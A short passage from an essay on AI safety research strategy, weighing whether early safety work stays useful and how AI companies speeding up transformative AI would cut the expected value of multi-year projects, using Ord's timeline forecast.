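Finally, Greenblatt argued that early work usually remains useful later and rarely does much harm. This seems right for most safety research. A reader of the Forethought essay objected that AI companies use the same reasoning to justify building more powerful systems, arguing that AI is coming soon, so careful people should lead its development. Another reader replied that the companies would build AGI whatever reasons their staff gave.

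If such a company brings transformative AI forward, everyone else has less time. On Ord's forecast, moving every possible date one year closer would raise the chance of arrival within five years from 20% to about 26%. A five-year project would then keep 74% of its value instead of 80%, and a project that was barely worth starting would no longer be worthwhile. The people running those projects can't make up the loss by specializing, and they may have had no say in the company's decision.
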